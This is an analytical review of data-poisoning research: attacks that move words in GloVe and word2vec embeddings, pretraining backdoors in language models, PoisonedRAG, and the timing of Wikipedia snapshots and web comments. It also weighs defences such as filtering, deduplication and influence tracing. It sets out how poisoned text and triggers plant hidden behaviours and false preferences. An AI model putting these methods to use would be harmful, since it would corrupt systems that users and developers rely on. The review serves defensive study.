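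The variants with "and" did much worse than the paper's wording suggests. Schuster and colleagues write that these variants let the attack survive aggressive filtering, but the lenient one left only 30% of words ranked under 10, compared with 25% for the plain attack. The strict one did somewhat better at 40%, although it was the weakest attack before filtering. Their conclusion that perplexity filtering is ineffective therefore depends mainly on the variant with existing phrases. (The conclusion mistakenly calls the filtered sentences "low-perplexity" instead of high-perplexity.) The test also left out GloVe and the two-word sequences that work so well against it.

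Perplexity filtering had similar trouble with a different attack. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) hid 50 poisoned examples in the training set of a program that judges whether film reviews are positive. They ranked all 6,970 examples by GPT-2 perplexity and inspected the 622 least likely, about 9%, but found only 18 of the 50. Random inspection would have found four or five, so perplexity did help, but genuine reviews also contain plenty of odd sentences, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary aside, #9 never quite ignites".

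Other filters might do better. *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of how crafted text can plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, found that a ready-made text-quality classifier marked all the crafted text as low quality. But the researchers hadn't tried to disguise that text, so the result doesn't show how such a classifier would handle sequences made of existing phrases.

### Defences that Schuster and colleagues did not try

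Removing duplicates is an obvious defence to consider, because the attack on GloVe can rely on many identical copies of a two-word sequence. If each copy is a separate tweet, deleting exact duplicates would leave just one. On Wikipedia, however, a program that removes only duplicate articles would not remove a sequence repeated across 40 different articles.

The attacker could also switch to the longer sequences, which differ from one another. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) found that similar variation got past a simple filter in a different attack, which puts false texts in a database that a language model consults before answering. Removing exact duplicates left that attack's success rate unchanged, at 97% in one test, because a language model had written part of each text differently.

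A defender could instead control who contributes to the text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) deals with attackers who edit Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot, so the edit needs to last only a few minutes. One proposed remedy is to save articles in random order over a longer period, which makes the right moment harder to predict. This assumes that the attacker can't keep restoring the text from other accounts after editors remove it. A more thorough remedy is to hold the snapshot back, perhaps for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. This would probably work well against the plain attack, since a human editor can easily spot a string of 11 unrelated words. But Twitter has no comparable editors to correct other people's posts.

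Adding trusted text to an open corpus would probably be a much weaker defence. An invented word doesn't appear in the trusted text, so all its co-occurrence counts would still come from the attacker.

Comparing embeddings from successive versions of a corpus could reveal words that have moved suspiciously far, but a word's nearest neighbours also change without an attack. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on the same *New York Times* arts articles, with different random starting values. On average, any two of the resulting embeddings shared only four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international". The collection had only about 28,000 sentences, but *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) also found instability on Wikipedia, where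 changing the sample of text altered neighbours about as much as changing the random starting values.

A detector that raised an alarm at every new neighbour would therefore be useless, but one that looked for very large moves might be useful. In the main benchmark, the attack on GloVe typically moved a word past almost half the vocabulary, far more than a reshuffle among close neighbours. The defender could also train several embeddings on each version to measure the ordinary variation. Real changes in meaning would still cause some false alarms, and an invented word would have no earlier position to compare with.

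If a word has moved suspiciously, the defender would want to find the text responsible. This is easy for an invented word, because a plain text search finds every sequence that contains it. An existing word may appear in thousands of harmless sentences, but a method for tracing stereotypes could help. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) estimated, without retraining, how removing a given document would change GloVe's vectors. They subtract the document's co-occurrence counts from the total and hold the context vectors and biases fixed. Each word's new vector then depends only on its own row of counts, which makes the calculation fast enough to repeat for every document.

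The estimates closely matched the results of retraining, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every setting. In the *New York Times* corpus, removing the 0.07% of articles that the method selected reversed the measured tendency to associate men with science and women with the arts. On Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten most influential documents reduced that measure by 40%, while removing ten chosen by a simpler calculation from PMI reduced it by only 4%.

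A defender could replace the measure of stereotypes with the cosine between two suspicious words and rank documents by their effect on it. The method underestimated the largest changes but put them in the right order, which is what a defender needs to find the poisoned documents. The attacker can't easily evade this search by leaving the source word out of the inserted text, as Wallace and colleagues did with their target phrase, because the source word's counts rise only when it appears.

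## Earlier and later research on poisoned training data

### The claim to be first

Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned from one body of data for a task that has its own, usually much smaller, data. Applications that use a ready-made embedding do this. Schuster and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first data-poisoning attack on transfer learning. That claim is too broad, because at least two earlier papers present such attacks.

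Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a program to recognise American traffic signs and planted a backdoor in it, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a yellow sticky note on the sign. They did this mainly through data poisoning, by adding pictures with labels of their choice to the training set. The backdoor survived when they retrained the program on Swedish signs, and accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was in the picture. Their attacker also trains the model and hands it to the victim, whereas the attacker in *Humpty Dumpty* only adds text to a public corpus.

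Research on graphs came closer to this attack. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as people and their friendships, and a node embedding gives each node a vector. DeepWalk, a popular method, takes random walks along the edges and feeds them to word2vec as if the nodes were words and the walks were sentences. Adding edges therefore changes the "text" that word2vec learns from.

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, added or removed a few edges in a graph to make two chosen nodes more or less similar. To make two nodes more similar, their program tended to link each one to the other's neighbours, much as the Humpty Dumpty attack uses second-order proximity. It could also change the similarity of a pair without changing either node's own edges, by linking one node's neighbours to the other's. They tested the attack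 only on link prediction, the task of guessing which edges are missing, and predicted them directly from the similarity of the vectors, without a second model that the attack could also have affected.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) poisoned a graph, retrained the embedding and then trained a separate classifier on the new vectors. On a graph of political blogs, adding 6% more edges lowered the classifier's performance by more than 23%. When they attacked individual nodes in a citation network, the classifier got 78% of them wrong on average, compared with 34% when they changed edges at random.

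Schuster and colleagues discuss this work and argue that their own is new. They point out that the graph method would be too slow for a vocabulary of millions of words, and that turning changes in a graph into changes in text is a separate problem. Both points are fair. They also say that Bojchevski and Günnemann considered only node classification, which isn't quite right, because the pair also attacked link prediction.

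Schuster and colleagues also call theirs the first attack on "two-level transfer learning", where poisoned data changes an embedding and the embedding then affects language tasks. The graph attack already had both levels, so this claim holds only for language. The graph classifier, though, labelled nodes of the same graph that the attacker had poisoned, while the name recogniser in *Humpty Dumpty* learned from labelled posts that the attacker had never touched. None of these earlier attacks had poisoned ordinary text to move words in an embedding and so mislead programs that learn from other data.

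Brunet and colleagues, who traced stereotypes in GloVe to particular documents, had asked much the same question about how changes to a corpus move words, but their aim was repair. Some of their results are also relevant to attacks. Removing 10,000 documents selected for their effect on GloVe, less than 1% of the *New York Times* corpus, also cut the measured bias in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the measure, only synonyms, so second-order proximity clearly mattered. The rarer a word was, the more its position changed.

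### Tampering with the model itself

An attacker who can supply the victim with a finished model has more direct control. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered BERT's weights (the numbers it had learned in training) so that a backdoor survived when the victim trained the model further on another task. The triggers were rare strings such as "cf". In a test on film reviews, inserting a trigger made the model label practically every negative review as positive in most settings. Accuracy on reviews without a trigger barely fell, from 92.9% for a clean model to 92.3% for one version of the attack.

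Schuster and colleagues change a word's vector through text. As part of their method, Kurita and colleagues did so directly, replacing the trigger's vector with the average vector of ten words associated with the answer they wanted, such as "great" and "amazing" for a positive review. Because the trigger is rare, the victim's own training data will seldom contain it, so further training will hardly change its vector. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021), Wenkai Yang and colleagues also studied the embedding layers of language models as a weak point.

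Attacks of this kind require the victim to use a file that the attacker has altered, while corpus poisoning does not. Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker might pretend to offer a copy of a standard model. A victim can avoid this by downloading the model from its original publisher, but this doesn't help against poisoned text, because an honest publisher may have trained on it without knowing.

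### Poisoning the text that language models learn from

The later paper *You Autocomplete Me* applied corpus poisoning to language models that complete code. It showed that an attacker who adds files to the code a model learns from can make it suggest insecure settings, such as a weak mode of encryption, in contexts the attacker chooses. The Humpty Dumpty attack instead controlled which words a program treats as similar.

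In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied poisoning during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large collection of mostly web text. They cite *Humpty Dumpty* among early attacks on models that are small by today's standards. They describe these attacks as planting hidden capabilities, but that description fits *Humpty Dumpty* poorly because its attack has no trigger and changes a word's meaning for everyone who uses the embedding.

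*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then gave them the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. The one that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Of the others, one made the model write gibberish when a trigger appeared, another made it repeat private instructions, and the third made it favour a particular product or a false claim. The third is the closest to *Humpty Dumpty*, because it needs no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the subject.

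The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million, were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues used the same amount of training text throughout, so their results don't show whether the share of poisoned text or the absolute amount matters.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000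 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most for a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and in experiments that poisoned only the fine-tuning data.

But 250 documents may not be enough for every purpose. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor right after pretraining, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Gibberish is also easy to teach, whereas Zhang and colleagues failed to make chatbots comply with harmful requests even with about 100 million poisoned tokens.

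Researchers now also use the term "corpus poisoning" for planting passages in a database that a language model searches. In *PoisonedRAG*, adding five false texts per question to a database of millions produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. This attack requires no retraining, so it can work as soon as the passage is in the database. Deleting the passage ends the attack, whereas an embedding stays poisoned after the text is removed from the corpus.

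### How the amount of text depends on the size of the corpus

The theory behind word embeddings suggests something similar to what Souly and colleagues found, at least for made-up words. In the PMI matrix behind SGNS, the entry for words u and v, when it is positive, is

log( C(u,v) · Z / (k · S(u) · S(v)) )

where S(u) is the sum of all of u's co-occurrence counts, Z is the sum of all counts in the corpus, and k is again the number of random words per true pair.

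Suppose u is a made-up word, so all its counts come from the attacker. If the rest of the corpus doubles in size but keeps the same mix of text, S(v) and Z both double and cancel out. C(u,v) and S(u) stay the same, so the entry doesn't change. For example, suppose u has a count of 40 with "server" and a total of 500, and k is 5. If "server" has a total of 100,000 in a corpus with a total of a billion, the expression inside the logarithm is 160, and it is still 160 if those last two totals double. The target word's entries don't change either, because all its counts double along with S(v) and Z.

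An attacker should therefore need about the same amount of text to give a made-up word the right neighbours, however large the corpus is. The amount is not exactly constant because the first-order term in the similarity formula has a divisor that grows slowly with the corpus. In the example, doubling the corpus would lower that term by less than 3%. An existing word is harder to move in a larger corpus because its ordinary counts grow too. If they double, the attacker has to double the added text to have the same effect. This is consistent with Brunet and colleagues' observation that rare words are more sensitive.

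Schuster and colleagues did not test this inference, and their experiments provide only weak evidence about it. Against SGNS, making an invented word a target's nearest neighbour took an average of 41 added sequences in 2 million sentences from Twitter, and 215 in the successful attacks on Wikipedia. Wikipedia is much more than five times as large as the Twitter sample, so the number of sequences needed grew, but less than in proportion to the size of the corpus. The two tests are hard to compare, though, because they used different target words and very different kinds of writing.

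The inference about made-up words parallels the result for language models but doesn't explain it, because a large language model has no matrix of this kind in which the growth of the corpus cancels out. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might make up for the extra clean text. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also halved and doubled the clean text for models of a fixed size and got similar results. The two cases are probably alike in that neither a made-up word nor an unusual trigger has many ordinary uses to compete with the attacker's.

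### Whether the text gets in and stays in

The attack needs only a small amount of text, but that text must reach the training data. Schuster and colleagues assume it will, arguing that public corpora are weakly monitored and that changes can survive until someone trains on them. They simulated the insertion rather than trying it on a live site.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examines this assumption for Wikipedia. The researchers cite earlier work that found editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average. But in their own data, from 18 months of edits, reversions took 2.5 hours on average. About half came within five minutes, and about 32% took more than an hour.

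Even a quick reversion can come too late if the attacker makes the edit just before a snapshot. The researchers could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when a snapshot would reach a given article. They estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, allowing for errors in the predictions and for how quickly editors revert changes.

The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below 6.5%. On the other hand, the estimate allows only one attempt per article. Estimates for Wikipedias in other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These figures matter for embeddings too, because training sets for languages other than English often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

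They calculate that their proposal to snapshot articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them from a bad edit that the attacker does not repeat. They also propose holding the snapshot back to give editors a day instead of five minutes to undo bad edits, which would raise the share they undo from 50% to 90%. The protection would be weaker for articles and languages with few active editors.

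Wikipedia is only a small part of the text that large language models learn from. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the comment sections of ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. When they inserted their own comments into saved copies, 71.9% survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives the share of crawled pages where an inserted comment would survive both steps, 0.13%.

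Graf and colleagues compare this 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages rather than of documents in a corpus. The 0.13% also assumes that the attacker tries every page. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data.

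Whether poisoned text survives also depends on how natural it is. Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the text for gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies and products. Rewriting would probably also remove the strings of unrelated words in the plain Humpty Dumpty attack.

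Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced this difference from 19 to 2.6 percentage points. After this tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

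This seems to conflict with the lasting preferences that Zhang and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But the results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable effect as lasting. A word embedding may get no later training at all, and an application that leaves the vectors unchanged, like the toolkit Carlson and colleagues tested, keeps the attacker's entire change.

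Graf and colleagues suggest several defences but do not test them. These include removing comments or filtering them separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing successive crawls of a page to flag new comments. Website owners could also require people to log in or limit how often they can post. Separating comments from the main text would do little to protect an embedding trained on Twitter, where every item is a user's post.
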